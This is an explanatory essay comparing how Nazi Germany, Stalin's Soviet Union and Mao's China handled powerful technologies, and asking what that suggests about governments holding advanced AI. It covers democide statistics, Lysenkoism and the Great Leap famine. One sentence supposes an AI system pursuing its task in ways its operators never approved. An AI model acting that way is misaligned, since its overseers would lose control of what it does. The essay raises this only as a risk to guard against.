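# Would governments manage advanced AI better than past dictatorships managed powerful technologies?

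## What does the comparison claim, and what would count as managing AI well?

People who doubt that governments can safely hold advanced AI often argue from history. They cite five dictatorships (Nazi Germany, Stalin's Soviet Union, Maoist China, Iran and North Korea) as evidence of what states do with powerful tools, and conclude that states would do something similar with AI. A dictatorship, or autocracy, is a state whose people cannot remove their rulers in free elections.

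Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose systems of 2026 and the stronger ones that developers expect to follow, up to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every kind of intellectual work. The systems of late 2026 are not superintelligent, but they can finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, work alone or in large teams, and have proved mathematical theorems that had been open for decades. They also make mistakes that a careful employee would not, and the methods for controlling them are imperfect. Their more routine abilities may matter most to a government, because they can read, sort and summarise more messages and files than any ministry could hire people to process.

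### The argument from the death tolls

The strongest version of the argument is that states did the worst deliberate harm of the last century, and advanced AI would make them stronger by helping them watch their populations, direct their armies and break into other countries' computers. A state that gains power without gaining restraints will probably use some of it to do harm. The argument can hold even if some governments never misuse AI. If a few regimes do nearly all the damage, even a small chance of one such regime having AI is serious.

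*Why Orwell would hate AI*, a short piece from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that totalitarian regimes, which seek control over all of social life, killed over 100 million people in less than 100 years, and that AI could help the next one entrench itself, perhaps permanently. The author puts the chance of such permanent rule at much less than 1% but still thinks the problem is worth working on. The organisation's longer article, *Stable totalitarianism*, also reports a higher estimate from the economist Bryan Caplan, who gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government arises within a thousand years and then lasts a thousand more.

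The best-known figures behind the historical claim come from the political scientist Rudolph Rummel's *Death By Government* (1994). He used "democide" to mean murder by government, including genocide, massacre, lethal labour camps and deliberate famine, but not the deaths of soldiers in battle. He collected more than 8,100 estimates from over a thousand sources, set a low and a high figure for each of 219 regimes or groups, and added up values from the middle of each range. His total was almost 170 million dead between 1900 and 1987, compared with about 38.5 million killed in battle. Fifteen regimes that each killed at least a million people accounted for 151 million of the 170 million. Totalitarian states killed nearly 138 million, and democracies killed about 1% of the total.

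Rummel's total is much less certain than its precision suggests. In a statement that Marginal Revolution's *Democide* (2005) reprinted, he explained that two books, one of them a biography of Mao, had led him to make a major revision. *20th Century Democide*, the summary page on his website, puts the century's total at 262 million. He reached it by adding two items to an earlier 174 million: 38 million for China's famine of 1958–62, which he had previously entered as zero, and 50 million for deaths under colonial rule. Adding the famine deaths depended on a single judgement about whether the famine was intentional. Britain and France had elected governments at home while they ruled their empires, so if even a tenth of the colonial deaths were attributed to democracies, the democratic share of the total would more than double.

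For the Soviet Union, by contrast, later research suggests lower death tolls than Rummel's. Rummel attributed almost 62 million deaths to Soviet governments and thought that almost 40 million people had died in the Gulag, the system of forced-labour camps. In *Who was worse, Hitler or Stalin?* (The New York Review of Books, 2011), the historian Timothy Snyder drew on two decades of work in archives that opened after the Cold War. He put deaths in the Gulag under Stalin at two to three million. He estimated that the Stalinist state deliberately killed about six million civilians, or nine million if foreseeable deaths from deportation, hunger and the camps are included. His corresponding figures for Nazi Germany are about 11 million and just over 12 million. Rummel's Soviet total covers seventy years and Snyder's covers only the Stalin period, but that difference explains only part of the gap.

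Part of the problem is Rummel's method. He assumed that figures that were too high or too low would roughly cancel out, but when most of the available guesses are too high, the middle of the range is too high as well. Dulić (2004), in *Tito's Slaughterhouse*, checked the estimates for communist Yugoslavia and found that they rested largely on hearsay and highly biased authors. Barbara Harff, a scholar of genocide, similarly wrote in *The Comparative Analysis of Mass Atrocities and Genocide* (2017) that Rummel almost always chose numbers close to the highest guesses. She still defended the project, because few perpetrators count their victims accurately and nobody can produce global data that is beyond criticism.

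Much of the argument survives as a claim about some states. Even by Snyder's lower figures, two regimes deliberately killed about 17 million people between them. The argument is much weaker as a claim about states in general, which Rummel never made. He argued that killing rises as restraints on rulers fall ("Power kills, absolute Power kills absolutely"), and his remedy was democratic freedom. Using his total against all governments alike means ignoring his breakdown by type of government.

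Democracies are not blameless in that breakdown. Most of their victims were foreigners killed in wartime, as in the bombing of German and Japanese cities or the American conquest of the Philippines, and Rummel thought secrecy and censorship had made those killings possible. The same concern applies to AI, because soldiers and intelligence agencies will use much of it in secret.

Harff also doubted that unchecked power causes mass killing by itself, and called it a permissive condition. Saudi Arabia is among the most authoritarian states in the world, yet its executions number in the hundreds. Sri Lanka was a democracy in 1989–90, when its government sent out squads that killed between 13,000 and 30,000 members and suspected supporters of a rebel party. But in her statistical work, when other risk factors were present, state failure was three and a half times as likely to lead to genocide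 or political mass murder under an autocracy as under a democracy.

### Types of regime and the rules inside them

A regime type is a broad class of political system, such as democracy or autocracy, which scholars judge by how rulers gain power and how they can lose it. In *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) define an electoral democracy as a state with free, fair and recurring elections, votes for all adults, and enough freedom of speech and association for parties to compete. A liberal democracy also has courts and a legislature that can hold back the executive, and civil liberties that apply equally to everyone. The report counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. A country's regime type can change while it is building the technology. For the first time in over fifty years, the report did not rate the United States a liberal democracy, mainly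 because power had moved so quickly to the president, though it found American elections largely unaffected.

Autocracies differ in how much of society they control and in who makes the decisions at the top. *Statistics of Democide* (1997), Rummel's companion volume, separates authoritarian states, where churches and businesses keep some independence and so restrain the rulers a little, from totalitarian ones, where no independent institution remains. Totalitarian control extends to work, belief and private association. Under personalist rule, one leader dominates decision-making at the expense of the party, the army and the ministries. Stalin's Soviet Union was both totalitarian and personalist, but a personalist ruler can also lead a weak state that controls very little.

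Some scholars use "regime" more narrowly. In *New Data Set*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) define it as the formal and informal rules that determine the group from which leaders come and who can influence them. By that definition, Iran has had two autocratic regimes since 1925, the monarchy that fell in 1979 and the clerical state that replaced it. The sceptics' list refers to the clerical state.

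Institutional design means the rules and bodies that decide who controls a technology, who can inspect it and who can stop it. It is more specific than regime type, because two democracies can have quite different designs for the same technology. Examples include a judge who must approve each wiretap and an inspector who can shut a reactor down. Such bodies belong to a wider set of checks on power, meaning anything that can expose or block a ruler's decisions, including elections, legislatures and a free press. A rule that nobody enforces is only a symbolic safeguard, whatever constitution the country has.

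### Four tests

A death toll is a poor measure of how well a state manages a technology because it doesn't show why people died, and different causes need different remedies. Rummel first treated 38 million famine deaths as not murder, and later as murder. Someone else might attribute them to a government's failure to notice that its policy was killing people and reverse it. Protecting people from a murderous ruler requires different measures from protecting them from a ruler who hears no bad news, and a government would need both kinds of protection for AI.

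Four questions help us judge how well any state manages a powerful technology. Do its leaders use the technology to kill, repress or spy on people, at home or abroad? Does the state prevent accidents, meaning unintended harm, such as a reactor leak or an AI system pursuing its task in a way its operators never approved? How quickly does it correct errors, which requires learning that a policy or machine is doing harm and changing it? Can it run the technology competently, with people who understand it and equipment that works?

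Competence and benign use can easily occur without each other. An efficient secret police is competent but malign. A welfare office that buys an AI system to find people in hardship has a benign aim, but it is incompetent if it cannot tell when the system is wrong. For whole countries, economic growth is a rough measure of competence. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) compared annual growth in 176 countries from 1961 to 2010. Democracies averaged 2.4%, autocracies in which a party, an army or a legislature constrained the leader 2.31%, and personalist autocracies 1.37%. Producing growth differs from running a nuclear programme or an AI laboratory, but the figures do suggest that a government can deny its people a free vote and still manage complicated affairs about as well as a democracy.

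Dictators also appear to differ in competence. Blattman and colleagues list several possible reasons for the personalist shortfall, and two bear directly on technology. Subordinates who fear punishment may keep bad news from the leader, which would slow error correction, and the leader may prefer loyal people to able ones, which would lower competence. It is hard to say in general whether these problems make a personalist ruler with AI more dangerous, because a ruler who cannot get a surveillance system to work can do less deliberate harm with it but may do more harm by accident.

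"Better than past dictatorships" is also a low bar, because a government could beat Stalin's record on all four tests and still manage advanced AI badly.

### Why five disasters give no rate

Sceptics chose the five regimes because things went badly there. Barbara Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, explained that studying only countries with a particular outcome can show what they have in common, but not whether the shared feature had anything to do with the outcome. Researchers must also study countries without that outcome, since they may share the feature too.

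Geddes's main example was the claim that repressing labour helps a country grow. Scholars had based it on a handful of fast-growing economies, usually Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, all of which kept trade unions weak. Geddes scored developing countries on labour repression and compared the scores with growth from 1960 to 1982. Within East Asia, more repressive countries tended to grow faster, and repression accounted statistically for 56% of the variation in growth. Across the wider sample, which included many stagnant countries that had also repressed their workers, it accounted for 7%, and more repressive countries tended to grow slightly slower.

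The same thing can happen with disasters. The numbers in this table are invented. Each row is an imaginary world in which exactly five autocracies have caused a catastrophe with a powerful technology.

| Invented world | Autocracies with the technology | Disasters among them | Democracies with the technology | Disasters among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 (50%) | 40 | 0 (0%) |
| B | 100 | 5 (5%) | 40 | 2 (5%) |
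| C | 100 | 5 (5%) | 40 | 8 (20%) |

In world A, autocracy is very dangerous and democracy is safe. In world B, the type of regime makes no difference, and in world C, democracies are worse. Someone who knows only the five autocratic disasters cannot tell which world is the real one. The familiar list has the same problem because it leaves out the autocracies that avoided disaster and all democracies, whether they did well or badly.

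The list leaves out many dictatorships. Geddes and colleagues identified 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 in countries of more than a million people. The list includes at most four of them, since Nazi Germany fell before 1946. Not all of the others belong in the comparison, because a government that never had a given technology could neither misuse it nor manage it well. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in case studies, warns that arguments of this kind often get stuck on which comparison group is proper. For AI, the sensible group is states that held a comparable tool, but people will disagree about which tools are comparable.

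Even Rummel's statistical tests have a version of this problem. *Statistics of Democide* started from 432 state regimes. Rummel kept all 141 that had committed democide but only 73 of the 291 that had not. Regimes that committed democide therefore make up about two thirds of his sample but one third of the full list, so the sample can't be used to estimate how common democide was. His comparison between types of regime is more reliable, because he included some regimes that had not committed it. But he picked those by hand to cover a range of cultures and political systems, and a random draw would have been safer.

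The five cases can still help explain how a harm came about by showing who gave the order, who knew, and who could have objected but did not. A low rate of disaster would not refute the sceptics, because their strongest argument rests on rare and enormous harms. But it would rule out concluding that governments in general cause such harms because these five did.

### Four answers

Some people think nobody should trust any government with advanced AI, because power on that scale would corrupt whoever had it. This is one reason they oppose nationalisation, in which a government takes ownership or direct control of AI companies or their models. Others follow Rummel and would trust democracies, because voters, courts and reporters can find out what officials are doing and make them stop. A third view is that particular institutions decide the outcome, whatever the type of regime. This fits the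 approach of *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), which studies AI systems in six countries, including the United States and China, and treats authoritarianism partly as a set of practices that can appear in any political system. A fourth view is that past dictatorships are not comparable, because their rulers needed soldiers, clerks and workers who might refuse, and a ruler with capable enough machines might not need them.

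## How did Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union use the technologies of their time?

Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union handled technology badly in three ways. They used some tools effectively to repress or murder people. In other cases, leaders let ideology overrule evidence that a method did not work. Both regimes also drove out, imprisoned or killed many of the people who understood the technology. These distinctions matter because better-informed officials could have spared Soviet farmers some useless methods but would only have made the Nazi deportations run more smoothly.

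### Punch cards, trains and poison gas

In the 1930s, governments used Hollerith machines to process millions of records. Clerks punched each person's details into a card as a pattern of holes, and the machine sorted and counted the cards. A 1933 photograph of the German census office, in the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Locating the Victims*, shows a board of instructions that lists 3 as the code for Jews. Dehomag, a German company, supplied the machines. According to the statistics magazine Significance, a 1922 deal gave the American company IBM 90% of Dehomag, and IBM's head, Thomas J. Watson, had tea with Hitler in Berlin in June 1937.

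Historians disagree about how much the machines mattered. Aly and Roth, in *The Nazi Census*, trace how German officials and machine makers learned to collect data on the whole population, and then on Jews and other minorities. They see the statistical work as part of the persecution. Edwin Black's *IBM and the Holocaust* describes Dehomag's role in detail. By contrast, Kistermann (1997), in *Locating the victims*, examined the German censuses of 1925, 1933 and 1939 to rebut the claim that the authorities used the results in the Holocaust.

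The museum's account is closer to Kistermann's. The Germans and their collaborators found most victims through paper records and local knowledge. They used the membership lists of Jewish communities, church registers that showed who had converted, tax files and police registries. They also forced Jews to identify themselves, and neighbours often pointed out who lived where. From 1938 the government stamped a "J" in Jews' passports, and in September 1941 it made them wear a yellow star. Systematic deportations from Germany began the next month.

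The 1939 census recorded "race", so officials could use Hollerith machines to work out how many Jews lived in a given city, but these totals did not include anyone's address. In 1942 the SS, which ran the concentration camps, installed Hollerith machines at the camps' headquarters to track living prisoners and their trades, so that a camp short of tailors could get some from another camp.

The best reason to doubt that the machines were central is where the victims lived. About 4.5 million of the six million Jews whom the Nazis and their collaborators murdered lived in Poland, the Baltic states and the Soviet Union, where the museum thinks such machines would not have been available. The genocide would probably have been nearly as large without them. Aly and Roth's wider warning about collecting data still applies, though, because the paper lists were data too, and churches and tax offices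 had compiled many of them for ordinary reasons. Any government can now combine such lists quickly, which clerks in 1941 could not do.

Trains and chemicals were more directly part of the killing. The German state railway carried Jews from much of Europe to killing centres in occupied Poland and charged the SS fares for them. At Auschwitz, the SS murdered people with Zyklon B, a cyanide pesticide that German companies sold for killing lice and fumigating buildings. At Treblinka, Sobibor and Belzec, the guards killed people with engine exhaust. These were ordinary civilian technologies that needed little adaptation.

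The Nazi regime did not need death camps to kill on a huge scale. David-Fox (2016) points out in *From Bounded to Juxtapositional* that historians once associated the Holocaust mainly with the camps, until research on the "Holocaust by bullets" in the east changed that view. Squads with guns murdered well over a million people there, usually near their homes. Keeping one advanced tool away from such a government would have saved some lives but left it with plenty of other ways to kill.

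### Radio before and after the Nazis controlled it

Control of Germany's radio transmitters changed hands within days, which makes it easier than usual to separate the effect of the technology from the effect of whoever controlled it. In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) used that change to measure radio's effect on support for the Nazi Party.

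Until 1929, German radio stations largely avoided politics. Then the government of the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy from 1919 to 1933, began broadcasting political news that favoured it and kept the Nazis almost entirely off the air. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and gained control of the stations. Nazi politicians had spoken on the radio only four times in the previous ten years. In the five weeks before the election of March 1933 they spoke 28 times, and 16 of those speeches were Hitler's.

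The researchers estimated radio signal strength in 958 districts using the position and power of each transmitter and the terrain in between. They then compared how the Nazi vote changed in districts with good and bad reception, adjusting for population, unemployment, distance from large cities, earlier voting and other differences.

| Election | Who controlled the broadcasts | Actual Nazi vote | Estimated Nazi vote without radio | Estimated share of listeners persuaded |
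|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1930 | Weimar government | 18.2% | 22.3% | 36.8% |
| March 1933 | Nazis | 43.9% | 41.0% | 9.8% |

Transmitters stood in or near big cities, so the comparison could reflect some other difference between urban and rural voters. Two findings make that less likely. Signal strength had no significant effect on the Nazi vote in 1928, when radio was still apolitical, and the effect reversed when the broadcasters' politics did. The persuasion rates are less certain, because they depend on the assumption that four voters listened to each subscribed radio.

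Adena and colleagues explain that the Nazis persuaded fewer listeners than the democratic government did because the Nazi campaign was short and aimed mainly at poor workers, few of whom owned a radio. It is also easier to talk people out of voting for a party than into it. Hitler was already chancellor when he gained control of radio, so radio did not put him in office. It added three points in the March 1933 election, but by then the government had also arrested Communist leaders and Nazis had violently attacked their opponents' meetings.

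The effects under the dictatorship were worse. Adena and colleagues studied deportations of Jews up to 1942, which often followed denunciations by local people. They found that a stronger radio signal led to more deportations, with an increase of 21% for each standard deviation (the typical difference between a place's signal and the average). The propaganda depended on an audience willing to believe it, and it worked best in towns with a long history of antisemitism. The researchers measured that history partly by massacres of Jews during the Black Death of 1348–50. In towns that had a Jewish community during the Black Death but no massacre, the broadcasts seem to have reduced deportations.

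The Weimar government had made the Nazi takeover of radio easier. In the second half of 1932, it merged the regional broadcasters under the interior ministry and ordered every station to carry a daily government hour. A few months later, Hitler inherited a centralised system. People who want a democratic government to nationalise AI to keep it safe have to consider who might win control of that government later.

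### The V-2 killed more people in the making than in use

The V-2 was a long-range rocket that killed people mainly in London and Antwerp during the last year of the war. *"Wonder Weapons" and Slave Labor* (Neufeld, 2020) describes how prisoners built it. After British bombers hit the rocket centre at Peenemünde in August 1943, Hitler ordered production to move underground, and within days officials chose an old mine near Nordhausen. The first 107 prisoners arrived by truck from the Buchenwald concentration camp on 28 August, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Mittelbau Main Camp*.

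The managers wanted rockets urgently and considered the prisoners' health irrelevant. They saw no need for barracks above ground, so the prisoners slept in the tunnels while blasting went on day and night. By the end of the winter, 3,000 of them had died, and the SS had sent another 3,000 who were ill or dying to other camps. The death rate fell sharply in 1944, after the survivors moved into barracks and the tunnelling ended. The managers had also found that they had to treat workers slightly better to get well-made rockets.

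Neufeld attributes at least 10,000 deaths at this site to the V-2, compared with a little over 5,000 Allied deaths from its use. Nobody has counted the prisoners who died working on the rocket elsewhere, but he thinks there could be up to 10,000 more. The camp's memorial book lists 11,089 dead by name, but according to the Mittelbau-Dora Memorial's *The Numbers of the Dead*, it leaves out the roughly 3,000 sick prisoners whom the SS sent away in spring 1944, among others. Neufeld reports that 20,000 to 25,000 of the 60,000 people sent to this group of camps died. Most of the deaths he doesn't attribute to the V-2 came from digging tunnels for aircraft factories, almost none of which Germany finished.

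The V-2 programme was therefore incompetent as well as deliberately harmful. Neufeld considers it and Germany's other "wonder weapons" too flawed and premature to have had any decisive effect on the war. A ruthless state's advanced weapon can kill many people even if it works poorly, and most of the people killed by the V-2 programme died in the weapon's production rather than in attacks.

### How Lysenko defeated Soviet genetics

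Soviet genetics was strong in the 1920s. According to *Human genetics in troubled times and places*, the plant scientist Nikolai Vavilov was running 400 research stations with around 20,000 workers in 1925. In 1948, the state banned genetics. *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) traces how that happened.

In the late 1920s Stalin forced peasants into collective farms, which damaged agriculture and left people hungry, and officials demanded quick results from scientists. Trofim Lysenko, a young agronomist from a peasant family, offered them vernalisation, which meant chilling the seeds of winter crops and sowing them in spring. He said it would greatly increase yields. He also believed the plants would pass the change on to their offspring, which geneticists already knew to be false.

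Several leading experts called Lysenko's method promising in 1929 but advised thorough testing before farmers used it widely. The authorities ordered its immediate use in 1931. Lysenko could always promise more than his rivals because he did not have to keep his promises. Geneticists said they could breed new crop varieties in four to five years, and Lysenko said he could do it in two to three. After the famine of 1932–33, which killed about six million people, the agriculture minister asked Vavilov to fully assist Lysenko's work.

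By 1935 it was clear that vernalisation took far too much labour and could reduce the share of seeds that sprouted. A working system of error correction would have ended its use. But Lysenko blamed his failures on enemies, and Stalin, who was beginning his campaign of terror, liked the explanation. Vavilov lost the presidency of the national agricultural academy that year, and Lysenko took the post in 1938. Between 1936 and 1938, the state shot 12 of the academy's 52 full members on false charges. Lysenko and an ally then complained to the prime minister about Vavilov. The police arrested Vavilov in 1940, and he starved to death in prison in 1943.

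Vavilov's plant institute alone suffered greater losses under Stalin than all of German biology did under the Nazis. At least 10 of its leading researchers were shot or died in prison, 12 more spent years in prison or exile, and more than 26 lost their jobs. The Nazis arrested and murdered two biologists and dismissed 39.

Genetics survived in Soviet universities even then, and biologists kept criticising Lysenko until 1948. After the war, another famine killed about two million people, and Lysenko again offered a remedy, this time a wheat with branching ears. Stalin personally gave him 200 grams of the seed. Lysenko promised it would yield 15,000 kilograms a hectare, when ordinary wheat yielded 700 to 800.

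The academy met in Moscow from 31 July to 7 August 1948, with about 700 people present. Only eight of the 56 speakers defended genetics. In his closing speech, Lysenko announced that the party's Central Committee had read and approved his report, which made any further criticism a political offence. Three of the eight recanted at once. Of the other five, only the geneticist Joseph Rapoport never recanted, and the party expelled him.

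Universities dismissed 127 teachers that autumn, including 66 professors. Across the country, several thousand people lost their jobs or were demoted because of the meeting. Officials destroyed textbooks and the laboratories' mutant strains, and at least three scientists killed themselves. The party then imposed official doctrines on other parts of biology and threatened cybernetics, sociology and some of chemistry. It had also planned a meeting to condemn quantum physics and relativity, and dropped the plan only because nuclear research was too important to the military.

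The losses to farming are harder to measure than these losses to science. Borinskaya and colleagues attribute the famine of 1932–33 to collectivisation, grain seizures, drought and crop failure, so it would be wrong to blame Lysenko for it. The famine helped him rise because it made officials desperate for a quick solution.

Lysenko's story also shows that dictators can make mistakes even when people dare to bring them bad news. After the war, biologists and plant breeders sent the Central Committee many complaints about Lysenko, and Stalin eventually received reports of Lysenko's failures. But until the last years of Stalin's life, the leaders dismissed this evidence because they had decided that critics were enemies.

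### Dismissed scientists and imprisoned engineers

Nazi Germany lost much of its expertise through its own laws. In April 1933 the government required all state employees to prove "Aryan" descent and removed those with Jewish parents or grandparents, including university scientists. It exempted front-line veterans of the First World War until 1935.

In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) used the Nazi government's dismissal of scientists and the wartime bombing of Germany to compare how much science depends on people and on physical facilities. Losing 10% of scientists reduced research output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the loss lasted into the long run. Losing 10% of facilities reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, and output later recovered. By that measure, the government did more lasting damage to German science than the bombing did, by deliberately dismissing people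 who had not opposed it in any way that mattered to their work.

The Soviet police, by contrast, arrested experts and then discovered that the state needed them. Andrei Tupolev was the country's leading aircraft designer when the police arrested him in 1937 on a false charge of selling secrets to Germany. Russian Life's *Andrey Tupolev* describes how Stalin soon realised he needed such people and in late 1938 authorised a special prison camp near Moscow where they could design bombers. Russians called these prison design bureaus *sharashki*. The practice predated the aircraft bureau, since by 1932 the secret police had around nineteen specialists in plague and a related disease working on biological weapons in a converted convent.

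The bureaus did produce military technology. According to HistoryNet, Tupolev led a group of 150 specialists who worked under guard and designed the Tu-2 bomber, which served in the war. They followed specifications that Stalin sent through his police chief, Lavrenti Beria. In *Unknown Pages of Scientists' Courts Special Design Offices*, Shevyrin credits prisoners in similar bureaus in the Molotov region with important defence inventions.

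These engineers' successes don't show that terror helped Soviet engineering. They had been designing aircraft and rockets before their arrest, so their work in custody should be compared with what they would have done if the police had left them alone. The successes also come only from those who survived. Sergei Korolev, who later led the Soviet space programme, worked at a rocket institute. The state executed its director and deputy director in January 1938, and the police arrested Korolev that June. By the following year he was digging in a gold mine in the Kolyma region of Siberia. RussianSpaceWeb's *Sergei Korolev* dates his transfer to Tupolev's bureau to September 1940. By then the Soviet Union had wasted the skills of one of its best rocket engineers for more than two years, and he could easily have died.

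David-Fox, summarising research by the historian Asif Siddiqi, writes that officials also wrongly thought of forced labour as free, which led the police to target people in "useful" professions. They "recruited" geologists for mining operations by arresting them, though a more rational government might have spared them for their skills.

### How much depended on Hitler and Stalin

The ban on genetics probably depended most on Stalin. In October 1947 Lysenko wrote to him asking for official measures against his opponents, and Stalin answered within four days that Lysenko's kind of biology was the only scientific one. Stalin also personally reviewed the speech Lysenko gave on the first day of the 1948 meeting. Stalin believed that living things can inherit traits their parents acquired during life. Many biologists in France and Germany believed this too, but they had no power to close their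 rivals' departments.

Lysenko kept his influence for eleven years after Stalin died. Stalin's successor, Nikita Khrushchev, relaxed censorship and was far less violent, but also believed Lysenko's promises. In 1955 more than 300 scientists, including heads of the nuclear and space programmes, signed a letter asking the party to end Lysenko's dominance. Lysenko lost the presidency of the academy but stayed on as Khrushchev's adviser. Geneticists could work freely only after the party removed Khrushchev in October 1964. Two very different leaders made the same mistake, which suggests that the main fault lay in a system that let one politician settle a scientific question.

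Lysenko's biology found almost no support among scientists in East Germany, and Hungary began to undo its effects in 1953. Both countries were communist autocracies under heavy Soviet influence, so regime type alone seems unlikely to explain the Soviet ban on genetics.

Stalin directed the purge and could reverse any part of it, as he did for the aircraft designers. But most arrests did not need his attention. Colleagues denounced one another, sometimes to save themselves, and no independent court tested the charges. One charge against Korolev was that he had destroyed an experimental rocket plane, which was standing undamaged in the institute's hangar at the time. An independent judge could have sent someone to look and thrown the charge out.

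In Germany, Hitler set the aims and made some decisions himself, including moving rocket production underground. But much of the harm required other people to act on their own initiative. Armaments minister Albert Speer pressed for more underground factories, and the SS general who built them had earlier supervised construction of the gas chambers at Auschwitz. Ordinary people denounced their neighbours. By the summer of 1933, the regime had banned all other parties, closed the independent newspapers and abolished the trade unions. It took control of the courts over the next year and a half. After that, newspapers could not report the death rate in the underground factories, and judges could not stop deportation trains. The regime still relied on clerks, guards and train drivers who could in principle have refused, but most did the work.

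## Why did Mao's drive to modernise end in famine?

In 1958, when about 80% of China's workers farmed, Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to make the country an industrial power within a few years. The famine that followed killed more people than any other in history. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) gives a range of 16.5 to 45 million deaths. Unlike the Nazi killings, most of these deaths resulted from a policy that went wrong, which the government took about two years to reverse.

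### Communes, furnaces and record harvests

In August and September 1958 the Communist Party, with the army's help, merged China's villages into people's communes. By October, according to History Today's *Famine Within Reach*, 26,000 communes governed 99% of the countryside. Peasants ate in communal kitchens. The state banned private grain stocks and markets and stopped people from moving away, so families depended on whatever food their commune had left.

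The communes also built small "backyard" furnaces to make steel, and much of the metal was useless. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) reports that 41 million people, about a fifth of the farm workforce, left farming between 1957 and 1958. Some 17 million of them went into iron, steel and other heavy industry in the countryside, and 16 million moved to the cities.

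Officials told those who still farmed to plant seedlings far more densely than usual, based on Lysenko's mistaken theory that plants of the same species do not compete. Crowded seedlings often died. Grain output fell by about 15% in 1959. The government blamed the weather, which did play a part, but later researchers also blame the loss of farm labour and the seizure of too much grain.

But the harvest reports kept improving. Local officials competed to announce record yields, which they called "sputniks" after the Soviet satellite. On 8 June 1958 a commune in Henan province claimed a wheat harvest of about 15 tonnes a hectare, the same yield that Lysenko had promised Stalin from branching wheat. By late September the highest claim for wheat was 64 tonnes. Officials in Guangdong claimed about 450 tonnes of rice a hectare, while a good field today yields about ten.

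### Why nobody corrected the figures

In autocracies, officials who fear punishment report what the ruler wants to hear, so the ruler can't see that a policy is failing. In China this fear had a recent cause. In 1957 Mao had invited criticism of the party, disliked what he heard, and had nearly half a million people branded as "rightists". Many lost their jobs or went to labour camps. Criticising the state's grain policy was one of the main grounds for the label.

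*The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) compares about 1,400 counties by the number of people purged in each. Where the purge had been harsher, officials were more likely to exaggerate harvests and to take too much grain. In a famine year, a county with 226 purge victims would have had a death rate of about 28 per thousand, compared with 26 in a county with 55 victims. The difference is modest, but the purge probably frightened officials everywhere, and comparing counties can't measure an effect they all shared.

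Mao's government tried to discount its subordinates' exaggerated figures, but it still greatly overestimated the harvest. In November 1958 the vice-premier in charge of agriculture allowed for exaggeration and estimated the harvest at 425 million tons, or 375 million at the very worst. The real figure was about 200 million. The discount failed partly because provinces inflated their figures by such different amounts. Jilin overstated its output by 13% and Shandong by 308%, so no single correction could have worked for both.

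Beijing also had no independent way to check reported harvests. Newspapers printed the inflated claims, known as "sputniks". Grain markets were closed, so officials could not detect a shortage from rising prices, and local governments controlled the local statisticians. Fan and colleagues describe how the head of the national statistics bureau advised provincial statisticians to report whatever pleased their leaders but to keep the true figures in case Beijing asked for them.

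The leaders came to believe they had too much grain. At Mao's suggestion, they cut the area sown with grain, which fell from 134 million hectares in 1957 to 116 million in 1959. That year China also exported 4.16 million tons of grain, more than in any other year of the 1950s and 1960s.

Historians disagree about how much Mao knew about the famine. Fan and colleagues tried to find out by studying what officials did with grain. Beijing decided how much each province had to send elsewhere, while provincial officials decided how much to sell back to hungry villages. By 1959, officials were selling more grain back in provinces where the famine was worse, but Beijing did not start to spare the worst-hit provinces until 1961. Provincial officials therefore seem to have known about the famine well before Beijing did, although the study shows only when Beijing acted, and it may have known earlier.

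Some warnings reached the top. A few local officials reported grain shortages in 1959, and the central government told them to find their own solutions. That July the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Leap at a party meeting in Lushan. Meng and colleagues call him the only senior leader known to have raised the possibility of famine, but Fan and colleagues write that his letter to Mao attacked the false harvest reports without mentioning famine. Mao purged him, and frightened officials went on reporting large harvests. In late 1960, after news of mass starvation in the Xinyang area of Henan, Mao finally asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw.

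Mao was therefore badly informed, but he had also punished the people who could have informed him. Better measurement, which AI might now provide, would have solved only part of this problem. The evidence also bears on Rummel's decision to count these deaths as murder, because it suggests that Mao did not set out to starve the peasants but had made everyone too afraid to tell him that they were starving.

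### Why the best farmland starved

By Meng and colleagues' calculations, rural China had enough food on average in 1959 to avoid a severe famine, and people starved because the food was so unevenly spread. They calculated that the grain left in the countryside after the state had taken its share could provide about 2,330 calories per person per day. They put the average need at 804 calories to prevent mass deaths and 1,871 for heavy labour and healthy growth in children.

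The average is open to dispute. In He and Wu's county data, the grain left after procurement fell below 165 kilograms per person per year during the famine, or roughly 1,620 calories a day. The other estimate, for 1959, is 237 kilograms. An average of 1,620 calories is still about twice the lower threshold, but the margin would be much smaller.

More surprisingly, Meng and colleagues also found that death rates during the famine were higher in provinces that produced more food per head, a pattern not seen in ordinary years. Because officials had falsified the harvest figures, they estimated output from the weather, soil, land area and rural population. They then checked the pattern in 511 counties using the 1990 census, and found that counties with better growing conditions had fewer survivors among people born around the time of the famine.

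They attribute this to how the state collected grain. Officials set each region's quota in advance, based on past harvests, and aimed to take nearly all the grain beyond what peasants needed. Verifying a harvest often took more than a year, so quotas usually relied on figures at least two years old. A committee of about seven men made almost all the decisions, and Mao had cut its meetings from twice a week to six a year.

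A simplified example with invented numbers shows why this hurt productive regions most. In two regions, one more productive than the other, each person needs 100 units of grain, and the quota takes all expected output above that. Both harvests then fall 15% short of expectations.

| Per person | Richer region | Poorer region |
|---|---|---|
| Expected output | 200 | 120 |
| Quota, fixed in advance | 100 | 20 |
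| Actual output | 170 | 102 |
| Left to eat | 70 | 82 |

Both regions grow enough to feed themselves, but both go hungry, and the richer one is worse off. A 15% loss is 30 units in the richer region and 18 in the poorer one, and because the quota does not change, the whole loss comes out of what people eat. If the state waited for the harvest and took only the real surplus, it would collect 70 units from the richer region and 2 from the poorer one. People in both regions would keep 100, but the cities would receive less. False reports make the result worse. If the richer region's officials promised 220, the quota would rise to 120 and people would have 50 left.

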